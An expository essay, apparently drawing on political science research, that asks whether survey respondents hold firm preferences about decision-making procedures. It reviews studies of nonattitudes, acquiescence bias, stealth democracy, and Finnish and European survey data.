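# Whether the public holds firm preferences about political process

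## What a preference about political process is, and what would make it thin

When people disagree about values, a common proposal is that they agree on a fair procedure and accept its result. Two neighbours who will never agree about taxes can still agree to settle the tax rate by majority vote. The same proposal can apply to writing a constitution, or to choosing the values that developers train an AI system to follow. It works only if people really support the procedure. If they agreed to a vote without thinking about it, or because they expected to win, the losing side has little reason to accept the result, and the dispute shifts from taxes to whether a vote should decide them.

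Surveys often find wide agreement of this kind. Werner (2019), in *If I'll win it, I want it*, cites the European Social Survey of 2012, which asked how important it is for democracy that citizens have the final say through referendums. Across Europe, 72.2 percent of respondents gave a score of eight or more out of ten. Werner adds that academics and practitioners often treat such support as a reason to change political institutions. Whether it is a good reason depends on how firmly people hold those views.

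A process preference is a view about who should make a political decision and how, while a policy preference is a view about what they should decide. Suppose a town is considering a new road along its river. A resident's policy preference might be to build the road or to leave the riverbank alone. Their process preference might be for a council vote, a referendum, or a decision by the town's engineers after a traffic study. A resident can dislike the road and still think the council should decide. If the council then votes to build, that resident will grumble but accept the decision. The proposal about fair procedures relies on this behaviour.

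Political scientists disagree about how much of this behaviour to expect. In 2002 Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, in *Stealth Democracy*, complained that their discipline had long assumed that people care about results and hardly at all about the means. They argued that many Americans have "vague policy preferences and crystal-clear process preferences". Ten years later Bengtsson, in *Citizens' Perceptions of Political Processes*, began by doubting that people have ready-made opinions about decision-making procedures, because most people seldom think about them and have trouble forming stable opinions even on much simpler matters.

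### How a survey answer can mislead

Most people will answer an interviewer's question whether or not they already had an opinion. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) reported on a panel survey, which asked the same Americans the same policy questions at intervals of about two years, on subjects such as foreign aid, school desegregation and federal housing. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

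People do change their minds, so this alone proves little. Comparing three rounds of interviews gave stronger evidence. If opinions had shifted gradually, the second round should have predicted the third better than the first did, because less time had passed. But the first round predicted the third just as well. Converse could find only two explanations that fitted. Either some people deliberately switched sides every two years, which he rejected as nonsensical, or the public consisted of one group with fixed opinions and another that answered at random.

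Under the second explanation, if a share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else picks a side at random, the share who give the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that share to thirteen in twenty, or 65 percent, makes *s* 30 percent. So a question that everybody answers might measure the opinions of fewer than a third of them. Researchers call the other answers nonattitudes, meaning that the people who gave them had no opinion before someone asked.

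That figure is only an illustration, because Converse's two-group model did not fit every question equally well. It fitted almost perfectly for the most abstract question, which was about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power. Fewer than one American in five seemed to have a real opinion on it. The other questions fitted somewhat less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had genuinely changed their minds on those. To check whether the questions were simply bad, he picked out people who had shown an unprompted interest in a subject elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that subject were much steadier, even though they were asked the same questions as everyone else.

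Later critics were not satisfied. They held that most people do have stable underlying attitudes, and that vague survey language garbles them on the way out. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. "Measurement error" made up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question, they pointed out, and nobody could say what the error consisted of. Their own explanation begins with what they call considerations. A consideration is any reason for favouring one side of an issue over the other, and their theory makes three claims about how people use them:

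1. Most people carry opposing considerations on most issues.
2. When someone asks them a question, they average across whichever considerations happen to be in mind at that moment.
3. Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, with an advantage for those they have thought about recently.

On this account, an answer reflects a small sample of a person's mixed thoughts on a subject. Zaller and Feldman drew on the work of the psychologists Tourangeau and Rasinski, who described answering a question as four steps. A person decides what the question is about, searches memory for relevant thoughts, combines them into a view, and fits that view to the options on offer. Something in the interview can affect any of these steps.

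A Cold War experiment, which Zaller and Feldman retell, shows how large the effect can be. Researchers asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37 percent said yes. They first asked a second group whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. When they then asked this group the same question about communist reporters, 73 percent said yes. The second group had just been thinking about fair exchange.

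The theory also explains how a person can state a view emphatically and soon afterwards state the opposite. In May 1987 a teacher told interviewers that the country faced an educational crisis and needed to spend far more on public services. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and never mentioned the schools. Both answers were presumably sincere. How strongly a person states a view once is therefore a poor guide to whether they will state it again.

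None of these questions concerned procedure, so applying the findings to process preferences is an extrapolation. Bengtsson thinks it is a fair one, and that the problem is probably worse for process preferences because political process is complicated and rarely in the news.

### Having no opinion and being torn

Converse's random answerers and Zaller and Feldman's teacher both give unstable answers, and a researcher who sees only those answers cannot tell which kind of respondent gave them. The random answerers have nothing in mind on the subject, while the teacher is ambivalent, with many considerations that point in opposite directions.

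Ambivalence seems to be common. In the 1987 study that included the teacher, interviewers asked several hundred Americans about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and had them say what came to mind. Among people prompted to think before answering, roughly three quarters showed some conflict on each issue, either by making remarks on both sides or by saying outright that the question was hard. Even among those who explained themselves only after answering, between 36 and 48 percent did so. Coders had to judge conflict from rough interview notes, and Zaller and Feldman admit that the data are far from perfect, but it would take a lot of miscoding to account for all of the ambivalence.

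It is less clear how many people are torn about procedure, and Bengtsson sees arguments both ways. Reasons for and against any way of making decisions are easy to come up with, which should leave many people torn. But people can only be torn between reasons they have encountered, and many may never have encountered any. The difference between being torn and having no view matters to anyone who wants to build on public agreement. If a resident trusts the engineers' knowledge and also thinks that people who live by the river should have a say, discussion can help them weigh the two. If a resident has no thoughts on the matter, any opinion that emerges from discussion will be a new one.

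### The habit of agreeing

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a survey statement whatever it says. It is a particular problem for measuring views about process because researchers often read out a statement and ask whether people agree. Suppose half of a sample hears "Residents should decide on new roads" and 70 percent agree, while the other half hears "Residents should not decide on new roads" and 50 percent agree. Support for residents deciding is then 70 percent by the first wording and 50 percent by the second. If the habit of agreeing distorts both results equally, the best estimate is 60 percent, and a researcher who used only the first statement would have overstated support by ten points with no way to notice.

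Many do use only one. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, a study of the agree/disagree scales that researchers use to measure dispositions such as populism, found that political scientists often overlook acquiescence bias.

### Five tests

A process preference is thin if it fails any of five tests. A resident might, for instance, have told an interviewer that a referendum should decide the river road question.

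The rewording test is the easiest to run. The interviewer reverses the question, changes the order, or offers the opposite statement to agree with. If the resident now says that the council should decide, the original answer depended more on how the question was asked than on any view about referendums.

A forced trade-off makes people choose between procedures they might otherwise all approve of, such as referendums, councils and decisions by engineers. Similarly, Bengtsson's Finnish respondents rated four ways of making decisions above the midpoint of the scale but, when they had to choose, leaned towards elected representatives over both ordinary people and experts.

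People can support a procedure intrinsically, because they think it right whatever it produces, or instrumentally, because they expect it to produce the result they want. The two kinds of support look identical until the procedure may produce an unwelcome result. Brummel (2020), in *'You Can't Always Get What You Want'*, found that people who lose a referendum become less supportive of referendums in nearly all cases. Losing an election seems to make people more supportive of them. Werner describes American panel research in which support for a national referendum rose among people whose side had just lost.

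The test of time is to ask the same person the same question again months or years later, as Converse's interviewers did. The resident may give a different answer because they learned something in between, but answers that change in no consistent direction and for no reason suggest a thin preference.

The most demanding test is whether a preference survives reflection or leads to action. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, describes an ideal of "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones people would hold if they had unlimited information and gave it unlimited thought. Nobody can observe these attitudes, so researchers can only approximate them, for instance by bringing people together to learn about an issue and discuss it. Any change of view may then come from group pressure as well as from thinking. The test of action is whether the resident turns out to vote on the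 road. The Loop's *Why disillusioned citizens may back referendums in theory but not in practice* warns that people who are cynical about politicians may dismiss a referendum if politicians chose the topic. McKay (2026), in *Revisiting Public Opinion on Referendums*, starts from evidence that most citizens support popular votes in theory, and asks whether they want to vote on issues directly.

However, staying at home does not prove that a preference was thin. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse point out that people may want the opportunity to step in even if they do not currently intend to use it.

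An answer can pass one test and fail another, so a single pass is weak evidence of a firm preference. A resident who agrees with every statement will agree with the same one next year, and so pass the test of stability over time, but will also agree when the interviewer reverses the wording, and so fail that test. People can also pass by luck. Someone who picks one of two sides at random has a one in four chance of picking the same side in three interviews running, and Converse warned that such people cannot be distinguished from those with settled opinions. A resident who wants a referendum because most of the town shares their dislike of the road may give the same answer under any wording and against any rival procedure, for as long as the majority lasts, but that resident's firm preference is about policy. The torn resident wavers from one interview to the next but may settle on a considered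 view after an afternoon's discussion.

### Four views of what people want

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse believe that people want government to work out of sight, an arrangement they call stealth democracy. Democratic procedures exist, but they are not routinely visible and seldom need citizens' input. If this view is right, the underlying preference is real and should last. But enthusiasm for referendums should fade when people have to choose among options that include neutral decision makers, and few people should accept an invitation to take part.

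People may instead agree with general statements about process and make up their other answers on the spot. Bengtsson set out to check this possibility. If it is true, their answers should change with the wording of the question, contradict one another when procedures compete, and vary over time.

Werner's research supports the view that people back whichever procedure favours them. Such people know what they want, so rewording a question should not change their answers much. Their support for a procedure should weaken when they expect an outcome they don't want, and their preferred procedure should change from one issue to the next. But Werner thinks it most plausible that process preferences also have a stable part.

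Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, argue that people hold considered views and want more say. If so, people's preferences should survive reflection and, most importantly, people should act on them. To test whether they do, the researchers offered a national sample a real chance to deliberate with their member of Congress. Their main disagreement with Hibbing and Theiss-Morse is over what would happen if politics became less corrupt. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse expect that people would gladly leave politics alone, while Neblo and colleagues expect more of them to take part.

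## The view that people want government to work out of sight

In *Stealth Democracy*, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that more involvement in politics is the last thing most Americans want. In their view, most people don't want to make political decisions or advise those who do, and would rather not hear the details. Most commentators at the time thought the opposite. They took Americans for populists who distrust elites, would govern themselves if they could, and accept representatives only as mouthpieces.

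The argument starts from the premise that most people have strong feelings about few of the issues government deals with and assume that everybody else is much the same. They also believe that Americans share the same basic goals. *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse 2002) reports a 1998 survey in which 80 percent of respondents believed that Americans widely agreed about the country's most important problem. When asked to name that problem, only 6.5 percent gave the most common answer, crime.

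To people who believe in this consensus, politics makes little sense. They think that if everyone wants the same things, governing is a management job, and the managers should work out the best plan and carry it out. Debate seems like a waste of time, and compromise looks like weakness. When politicians fight anyway, they assume that special interests have influenced the politicians. Many people also dislike conflict itself, even when they can see a reason for it.

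On this view, people most dislike decision makers who profit from their position. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse compare citizens to children who care less about winning a privilege than about stopping a sibling from getting it. People will tolerate most policies as long as nobody uses the process to "feather their own nests". They want neutral officials who understand ordinary lives without needing instructions, and who would listen carefully if a citizen ever made a request.

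### Why people sound like populists

*Americans' Desire for Stealth Democracy*, the chapter in which Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2002) make their central case, reports that two-thirds of the public wanted ordinary people to have more input at the expense of elected officials. Yet many Americans also doubted that their fellow citizens were informed, competent or trustworthy, and people made clear they would rather not take much part themselves.

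On this theory, people who think little of their fellow citizens would still hand them power because the public is an obvious check on politicians who serve themselves. In the town considering a road along its river, a resident who suspects that councillors own land beside the route may well demand a referendum. If the councillors turned out to own none, the theory predicts that the same resident would happily leave the decision to them.

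A common survey question offers a single scale that runs from decisions by the people to decisions by elected officials. *Attitudes toward Specific Processes* (Hibbing and Theiss-Morse 2002) found that respondents put themselves in the middle and wanted some power to move from officials to the people. But the scale can't show whether people want to make more decisions themselves or only want selfish politicians to have less influence. Both ends include something people dislike, because leaving decisions to officials keeps selfish politicians in charge, and taking decisions away from them leaves everyone else with the work. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse therefore propose to measure the influence of selfish elites separately. They expect most people to want very little of that influence and very little of the work.

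Much of the evidence about whether people want to do the work of politics comes from eight focus groups that researchers held in 1997 in places from New England to California. Theiss-Morse quotes a woman named Carol, who had once gone to a city council meeting for a class but, now that she no longer had to go, stayed at home, where it was warm and *Wheel of Fortune* was on. Another participant, Michelene, said she would not volunteer for anything after leaving the room: "I'm lazy. I'm not going to do it." These remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that people long to take part and only need an easier way to do so. But they are only a few remarks, and a researcher chose them. Muhlberger (2018), in *Stealth Democracy: Authoritarianism and Democratic Deliberation*, objects that the researchers never analysed the focus groups rigorously. In a conversation like this, someone who finds politics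 dull can also sound much like someone who thinks it is rigged.

An experiment gives firmer support to the part of the theory about self-dealing. The psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues had found that people who felt able to put their case in an Illinois traffic and misdemeanour court accepted even unfavourable rulings more readily. A judge, however, gains nothing by ruling either way. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse tested the effect of having a say when the decision maker did stand to gain. Theiss-Morse reports that people who had told this person what they wanted were much more upset about both the outcome and the process than people who had not had the chance. Presumably losing feels worse when the decision maker has listened to you and then acted in their own interest. If most people think politicians are self-interested, giving the public a say could leave it angrier than before.

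Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also cite the months after 11 September 2001 as support for their theory. Nine in ten Americans approved of President George W. Bush's performance and three in four of Congress's, and trust in government reached its highest level in forty years. Yet power had moved from Congress, the states and the public to the president, the military and appointed officials. If people approved of government only when it answered to them, approval should have fallen. They conclude that people want responsiveness and accountability "to be unnecessary".

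They accept that patriotism was the main cause of the rise, but claim it also helped that the country for once shared a goal, partisan disputes had almost vanished, and politicians seemed to be working for everybody. (The exception was when leaders briefly closed the House of Representatives during the anthrax scare, which was unpopular.) But all of this happened at once, so we can't rule out that patriotism explains the whole rise. The episode does show that people can approve of a government that has become less accountable, at least for a few months in an emergency.

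### What is clear and what is left open

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse call the public's views about process "crystal-clear", but the clear part is quite narrow. People are sure that decision-makers should not benefit from their decisions at everyone else's expense.

That counts as a process preference, since it concerns who decides and how, but it mainly rules options out. In the river town, it rules out a council whose members own land along the route. A resident could hold it firmly and still care little whether an honest council, a referendum or the town's engineers made the decision.

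Theiss-Morse thinks that Americans would be quite happy to pay public officials the minimum wage, and happier still with laws that kept special interests away from members of Congress. Yet Levine, in *what it means that people prefer a businessman to a politician*, recalls a Harris poll from 1992, when the billionaire Ross Perot ran for president, in which 55 percent of respondents agreed that special interests would not influence him because he was rich. Paying politicians almost nothing and electing a billionaire are very different safeguards, and they make sense together only as attempts to find somebody who isn't in politics for the money.

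Hibbing and Theiss-Morse acknowledge that their scale for the influence of selfish elites does not show who or what would replace those elites. Catherine Rudder, a political scientist who debated the book with them at a Wilson Center roundtable, asked how we know process when we see it and, if the public wants certain processes, what keeps politicians from adopting them. She also thought that citizens do care about policies, perhaps only one or two each, and that those few can decide an election.

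The book suggests an answer to her second question. People tend to suspect self-interest unless they have clear evidence against it, so it is not enough for officials to be honest. They would also have to work under arrangements in which nobody could suspect them. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse admit that such arrangements are hard to design, so a politician can promise a referendum much more easily than a government that nobody suspects.

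This matters for the proposal that people who disagree about values should agree on a procedure. Two neighbours can agree that nobody should profit from the road and still disagree about whether to hold a referendum. Their agreement gives them both a reason to reject a corrupt decision, but it gives the neighbour who loses much less reason to accept an honest decision from a body he or she never wanted.

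### The 1998 survey

The theory gets most of its numbers from a national survey of 1,266 Americans, which Gallup carried out in the spring of 1998. It included four statements, now known as the stealth items, and asked people whether they agreed. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse later set out the results in Good Authority's *A surprising number of Americans dislike how messy democracy is*:

- Elected officials would do more for the country if they would "stop talking and just take action on important problems". 86 percent agreed.
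- Compromise in politics amounts to "selling out on one's principles". 60 percent agreed.
- Government would run better "if decisions were left up to successful business people". 32 percent agreed.
- Government would run better with decisions left up to "non-elected, independent experts rather than politicians or the people". 31 percent agreed.

Altogether, 47 percent wanted to hand decisions to business people, experts, or both. Theiss-Morse considers this a surprising level of support for rulers who would, in practice, be unaccountable to ordinary people.

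Researchers usually treat the last two statements as one, so a person can agree with up to three. On that count, Muhlberger reports, 93.5 percent of respondents agreed with at least one statement and 76 percent with two or more. Levine puts the share who agreed with two or more at about 70 percent. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse themselves say 27 percent agreed with every statement.

Most of the 93.5 percent comes from agreement with the first statement, that politicians should stop talking and act. Many people who like democratic debate have wished for that at some point, so the figure is weaker evidence about the country as a whole than it appears.

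Agreement with the three statements was 86, 60 and 47 percent. If the answers were unrelated, about 24 percent of people would agree with all three (0.86 × 0.60 × 0.47), about 72 percent with two or more, and 97 percent with at least one. The real figures are close to these. People who agreed with one statement were at most slightly more likely to agree with the others, and a habit of agreeing could explain that, since all the statements run in the same direction. (Neblo and colleagues later tried reversing them.) The survey shows that impatience with debate and compromise is common and that a large minority would hand decisions to business people or experts, but it offers little evidence that these ideas form a single view of how government should work.

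That is less damaging than it may look, because Hibbing and Theiss-Morse never claimed that everyone favors stealth democracy for the same reason. Some people hate conflict, and others don't mind it but think it pointless. A bigger problem is that the survey items leave out much of the theory. According to the theory, stealth democrats want to be able to step back in when they choose, but someone who wanted to abolish elections could agree with all four items. As Muhlberger points out, agreement doesn't establish that people want to keep an eye on their leaders, or that they are delegating only the complicated and boring decisions.

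The book acknowledges taking "interpretational liberties" with circumstantial data in its reading of the survey, and it calls its evidence "suggestive, not conclusive". It adds, fairly, that the populist reading is an interpretation too.

The overall levels of agreement have at least held steady since the late 1990s. In the autumn of 2015, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse put similar questions to 908 Americans paid to take part through an online platform, and 24 percent agreed with all of them. In early 2016, David Fortunato and Matthew Hibbing asked a nationally representative sample about the two alternatives to politicians, and 29 percent favored experts and 26 percent favored business people. Whatever the items measure was therefore more than a passing mood of the late 1990s, though steady totals do not show that the same people would give the same answers twice.

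### Whether people really want experts

The statement about experts does not specify who the experts are or what they would decide, so respondents have to imagine both. It also describes the experts as independent, which is most of the appeal for anyone worried about self-dealing. A person might agree while picturing doctors running a vaccination programme, but strongly object to economists setting their taxes.

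VanderMolen (2017), in *Stealth Democracy Revisited*, used more careful questions in a large American election survey in 2014 to test how much of the support would remain. Like Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, she found that people were not strongly attached to the standard ways of taking part in a democracy, which supports part of the theory. But when she measured the wish for experts more precisely and put expert decision-making into a contemporary context, support weakened, and she judged it shallow. The preference for experts therefore did badly on rewording, one of the five tests.

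In Scott Rasmussen's poll *61% Say Follow the People; 19% Say Follow the Government Experts*, only 23 percent of voters favoured letting government experts set policy without voter approval, and 66 percent opposed it. Asked what lies behind experts' recommendations, 55 percent said the experts' own political preferences and 25 percent said professional expertise. The 23 percent is not directly comparable with the 31 percent of 1998, because the question used the word "government" instead of "independent" and specified that voters would not have to approve the policy. Still, the pattern is what the theory would predict, since it holds that people support experts less when they suspect them of having an agenda.

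VanderMolen's result therefore makes the claim that people want experts to govern look weak. It weakens much less the claim that people want to be governed by anyone who will not take advantage of them, because experts would then be only one acceptable option, and people would drop them easily. This second version of the theory is harder to refute, but it also gives a government much less guidance.

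Hibbing and Theiss-Morse have since moved in that direction themselves. In *Who Do the People Want to Govern?* (2021), they and two co-authors write that research on process preferences rests largely on four items that are "not up to the task". In their new theory, people still want elites to make the important decisions, but only after those elites understand the real problems that regular people face. Theiss-Morse had said something similar in 2002, when she described officials in touch with ordinary lives, but none of the original four items was specifically about that wish.

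### A longer questionnaire

Hibbing and colleagues developed and tested more than fifty new items to replace the old ones. Twenty-one of the new items make up a battery that asks about ordinary people, politicians, scientists, doctors, generals, religious leaders and several others. They gave the battery to 800 Americans and used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Researchers call each group a dimension. A question's loading on a dimension shows how closely it follows the rest of the group, from near 0 (hardly at all) to near 1 (very closely). The Americans' answers fell into seven dimensions.

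Pilet, Vittori and colleagues (2023), in *Who do Europeans want to govern?*, put the same questions to at least 1,500 people in each of nine countries: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Ireland and the Netherlands. The answers fell into the same five dimensions in every country. They are therefore not just noise, since random answers would not have produced matching groupings across countries.

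One result supports Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's original explanation of why people sound like populists. Among Europeans, the wish for more referendums had a loading of 0.47 on the dimension for seeing politicians as corrupt and selfish, but only 0.29 on the dimension for faith in ordinary people's abilities. The habit of agreeing cannot easily explain the difference, because respondents expressed both attitudes by agreeing with statements. So calls for referendums seem to owe more to distrust of politicians than to confidence in voters, as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had argued. But a broader statement, that ordinary people should have as much power as possible, had a higher loading on faith in citizens (0.54) than on distrust of politicians (0.40), so some people who want more power for ordinary people apparently do have faith in them.

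The battery also separates support for experts from support for business people, which the older question combined. In America and in all nine European countries, support for scientific experts formed one dimension, and support for business leaders, generals and religious leaders formed another. Americans who wanted more power for business, military and religious leaders tended to be conservative and authoritarian, while those who wanted more power for scientists tended to be liberal. The 47 percent who chose experts or business people in 1998 may therefore have included two groups, each of which would have disliked the other's choice.

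The item most central to the theory was the statement that politicians who can't benefit themselves should have more political power. It did not belong clearly to any European dimension, and its highest loading was 0.31. People may have had no settled reaction to it, or nearly everyone may have agreed with it, since factor analysis picks out what divides people and misses what they have in common. Loadings can't distinguish between these explanations, but the share agreeing in each country would help.

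The public also does not look like a single bloc. In *More diverse than previously thought*, Rojon, Pilet and Vittori used a 25-item version of the battery to sort people in nine European countries into six types. "Pure technocrats" want power for experts and scientists alone, while "participatory democrats" want much more of it for ordinary citizens. "Stealth populists" want both independent experts and referendums, although they doubt that citizens are capable of governing. That combination makes more sense as a way of giving others the power to stop politicians than as a view about who would govern best. "Pure representative democrats" reject every alternative to elected politicians, so the wish to bypass politicians is not universal.

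### What stealth democrats want leaders to do

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe people who want caring, unselfish leaders and some quiet. Their later data don't quite fit that picture. In the 2015 survey, they left out the business item to avoid prompting thoughts of Donald Trump, then asked people to rate presidential candidates from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who agreed with all three remaining statements rated Trump 25 points higher than those who agreed with none. Forty percent of Republicans agreed with all three, compared with 16 percent of Democrats. They attribute this to Trump's promises to get things done, which may be right, but he did not campaign on keeping government out of sight.

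Muhlberger suspects instead that stealth beliefs grow out of authoritarianism, which he defines as a belief in deferring to authority whether or not there are good reasons to. Authoritarians would dislike debate because it makes authority look uncertain, and would like experts and business people because they are recognised authorities. If people delegate only because they think everyone agrees, they should have no fear of a random group of citizens talking politics. Muhlberger argues that authoritarians, by contrast, believe the "real" public agrees but expect trouble from an actual group of citizens.

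He tested this on 568 residents of Pittsburgh and 99 young Canadians who had taken part in organised discussions of public issues. Authoritarianism and related traits strongly predicted stealth beliefs, and those beliefs weakened after people had deliberated. If an organised discussion can shift the preference, it at least partly fails the test of reflection, so it is not entirely firm. But the people in these studies had agreed to discuss politics, which stealth democrats are supposed to avoid, so the most committed stealth democrats may not have taken part.

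Bloeser, Williams and colleagues, in *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022), compared the rival motives in a survey of about 1,500 Americans from November 2018. They used three of the stealth items, without the one about business people, and 23.7 percent of respondents held all three views. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1 for wanting quick decisions without debate, and then looked for what predicted it:

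| Motive | How they measured it | Difference in score, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort with disagreement | One statement about feeling uneasy when people argue about politics | 0.08 |
| Authoritarian attitudes | Four choices between traits that a child should have, such as obedience or self-reliance | 0.06 |
| Support for protective leaders | Five statements, including that leaders must sometimes bend the rules for "people like you" | 0.38 |

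Discomfort with disagreement, the motive in the original theory, weakly predicts the wish for quick decisions, by about as much as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had found. Together with age, party and other background facts, it explained 6 percent of the variation in scores. Adding authoritarian attitudes raised this to 7 percent, which gives little support to Muhlberger, although he had measured authoritarianism differently. Adding support for protective leaders raised it to 27 percent.

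Discomfort with disagreement led to a stronger wish for quick decisions only among people who liked protective leaders. Bloeser and colleagues conclude that many supposed stealth democrats want someone to win political fights for them more than they want to avoid those fights.

Some of the gap between 0.38 and the other figures may come from the method. The stealth items and the protective-leader items are both sets of statements to agree with, so a respondent who agrees with everything scores high on both. The questions about children make people choose between answers, so a habit of agreeing doesn't affect them. Two of the five statements also mention "American values", which might have measured patriotism or party loyalty. When the researchers kept only the two statements about attacking rivals and bending rules, the figure fell to 0.28. That is still several times larger than the other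 figures, but the habit of agreeing could inflate it too. A figure of this kind shows who is more likely to want quick decisions, but not what share of stealth democrats would accept a leader who breaks the rules.

If the finding holds, the "crystal-clear" preference may be an objection to other people benefiting from self-dealing rather than to self-dealing in general. Someone who objected to all self-dealing would also object to a leader who bends the rules for people like them. *Stealth Democracy* allows for the narrower objection. In a passage on efforts to form a new government in Afghanistan, it suggests that each ethnic group mainly wanted to be sure that the others could not get the upper hand, and that Americans are no less sensitive to the power of rival groups. People with that concern could all tell an interviewer that nobody should profit from power, even if each of them objects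 only to other groups profiting.

It is impossible to say whether the people in the 1998 survey were like that, as Bloeser and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents were not asked about leaders who bend the rules, because there seemed to be no pressing reason to do so at the time.

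## The view that people agree in the abstract but have no settled view of particular procedures

Bengtsson set out to check the view that people accept general statements about how a country should make decisions, but many have no settled opinion about who should make a particular decision. On this view, they work out an answer when asked.

### Principles and cases

In the 1950s many political theorists believed that a democracy could survive only if its citizens agreed on the fundamentals. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, collected examples of this claim and complained that theorists rarely explained which fundamentals they meant or how many citizens had to agree. Some theorists also contradicted each other. One thought democracy might need people to treat its values as absolutes, while another thought it needed them to accept that different people see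 different aspects of the truth.

Prothro and Grigg suspected that the theorists had reasoned from what citizens of a democracy logically should believe to what they must believe, and from there to what they do believe. Surveys had already found wide support for most of the general principles, but the theorists offered no such evidence for the more specific ones.

Prothro and Grigg interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, to find out whether they agreed on both general principles and specific cases. Interviewers read out five general statements, including that democracy is the best form of government, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. They also read out ten statements about specific cases, and the general principles implied an answer to each. If every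 citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, for example, a city should not let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on a project that taxes will pay for. If officials should be chosen by majority vote, a legally elected mayor should take office even if the mayor is Black or a Communist.

Agreement reached 98 percent, but only on a few general and vague questions. *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, a later critique, notes that the agreement on abstract ideals cut across differences of education, income, age, sex and party. Agreement broke down on specific cases. People did not generally agree on who should have freedom of speech, and Prothro and Grigg concluded that the bulk of society rejected even the idea that every vote should count equally. They did not expect this to surprise anyone who had lived in a democracy, and compared it to a churchgoer who sings the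 creed with fervour but abandons the same ideas when they are put in plainer language.

Some of the gap may come from the wording. The democratic answer was to agree with all five general statements but to disagree with six of the ten specific ones, so a habit of agreeing would have raised support for the principles and lowered support for many of their applications. This can't be the whole explanation, because there was also no consensus on the three specific statements about allowing someone to make an unpopular speech, where the democratic answer was to agree.

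It is also unclear whether the respondents were confused. Prothro and Grigg accept that there are good arguments for the answers they scored as undemocratic, and claim only that those answers conflict with the general principles. In the town considering a road along its river, a resident might think that everyone should generally have an equal say, but that only the people who will pay for the road should vote on it. That resident has a view about the road vote and has made an exception to a principle. The study shows that people don't apply democratic principles as a theorist would, which is enough to undermine the claim about consensus. But because each person was interviewed only once, it doesn't show that they made up their answers. The two cities were also university towns with unusually well-educated voters, so we can't infer from them how large the gap was nationally.

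McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, compares these results with what the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested after studying how one community made decisions. Dahl inferred that a stable democracy needs most people to accept its procedures, but not to believe they are superior. He also guessed that people who are active in politics agree on democratic norms more than other voters do.

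If Dahl was right, shallow agreement is less of a danger than the theorists feared. A resident who has never thought about why the council makes the decisions may still accept them. But this acceptance probably depends on the procedure being familiar, so it would be of little help to someone proposing a procedure the town has never used.

### Finns who liked every option

Prothro and Grigg mostly asked about rights within a democracy, while Bengtsson asked more directly who should make political decisions. She analysed answers from the 806 people in the 2011 Finnish National Election Study who completed both an interview and a questionnaire. The interview and questionnaire together included nine questions about decision-making, in three formats. The table gives the average answer to each, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

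| Format | What respondents judged | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree (0) to agree (1) | Decide important national issues by referendum more often | 0.61 |
| Disagree (0) to agree (1) | Arrange political discussions for ordinary people, in support of representative democracy | 0.64 |
| Disagree (0) to agree (1) | Leave decisions to independent experts rather than politicians or the people | 0.32 |
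| Worst way (0) to best way (1) | Regularly ask citizens for their opinions | 0.70 |
| Worst way (0) to best way (1) | Make it easier for people to take part and discuss important decisions | 0.72 |
| Worst way (0) to best way (1) | Let elected politicians decide | 0.63 |
| Worst way (0) to best way (1) | Let experts in different areas decide | 0.57 |
| Choice between two | Ordinary people (0) or elected representatives (1) | 0.68 |
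| Choice between two | Independent experts (0) or elected representatives (1) | 0.71 |

Respondents rated all four procedures in the middle group above the midpoint, although politicians and experts can't both be the best people to make the same decision. They also wanted more referendums, yet leaned clearly towards elected representatives when the alternative was ordinary people. Bengtsson thought the averages seemed to reflect a tendency to rate everything highly.

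Support for decisions by experts depended heavily on the question. Letting experts decide scored 0.57 as a way of making decisions, but the statement that Finland would run better if decisions were left to independent experts scored only 0.32, even though people's tendency to agree with statements should have raised the second figure. The most likely reason is that the statement, which comes from Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, specifies that experts would decide "rather than politicians or the people". People can want experts to make some decisions without wanting them to replace everyone else.

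Both forced-choice questions put elected representatives at the high end of the scale, so people who tend to pick high numbers would have seemed to favour representatives. Bengtsson doubts that this had much effect, because answers to a question with the same layout, about whether politicians should debate thoroughly or get on with deciding, averaged 0.48. Respondents never had to choose between ordinary people and experts, so the survey can't give a full ranking.

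Averages also can't show whether any one person's answers were consistent with each other, so Bengtsson analysed the answers in two further ways. The results support somewhat different conclusions.

She first used factor analysis, the method that Hibbing and colleagues later applied to their longer questionnaire. The nine questions formed three sensible groups, about elected representatives, citizen involvement and experts, which together accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in answers. People had therefore not been answering at random. The expert group included questions from all three formats, so the questionnaire's layout alone did not produce it.

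The two expert questions with such different averages, 0.57 and 0.32, both belonged to that group. Factor analysis ignores averages and looks at whether people who are keener on experts than others on one question are also keener on the other. Here they tended to be. The wording greatly changed how popular experts appeared to be, but the answers still reflected a real difference in how much people liked the idea. A government could learn something from either question about who is most open to expert decision-making, but the two would give opposite answers about whether most people support it.

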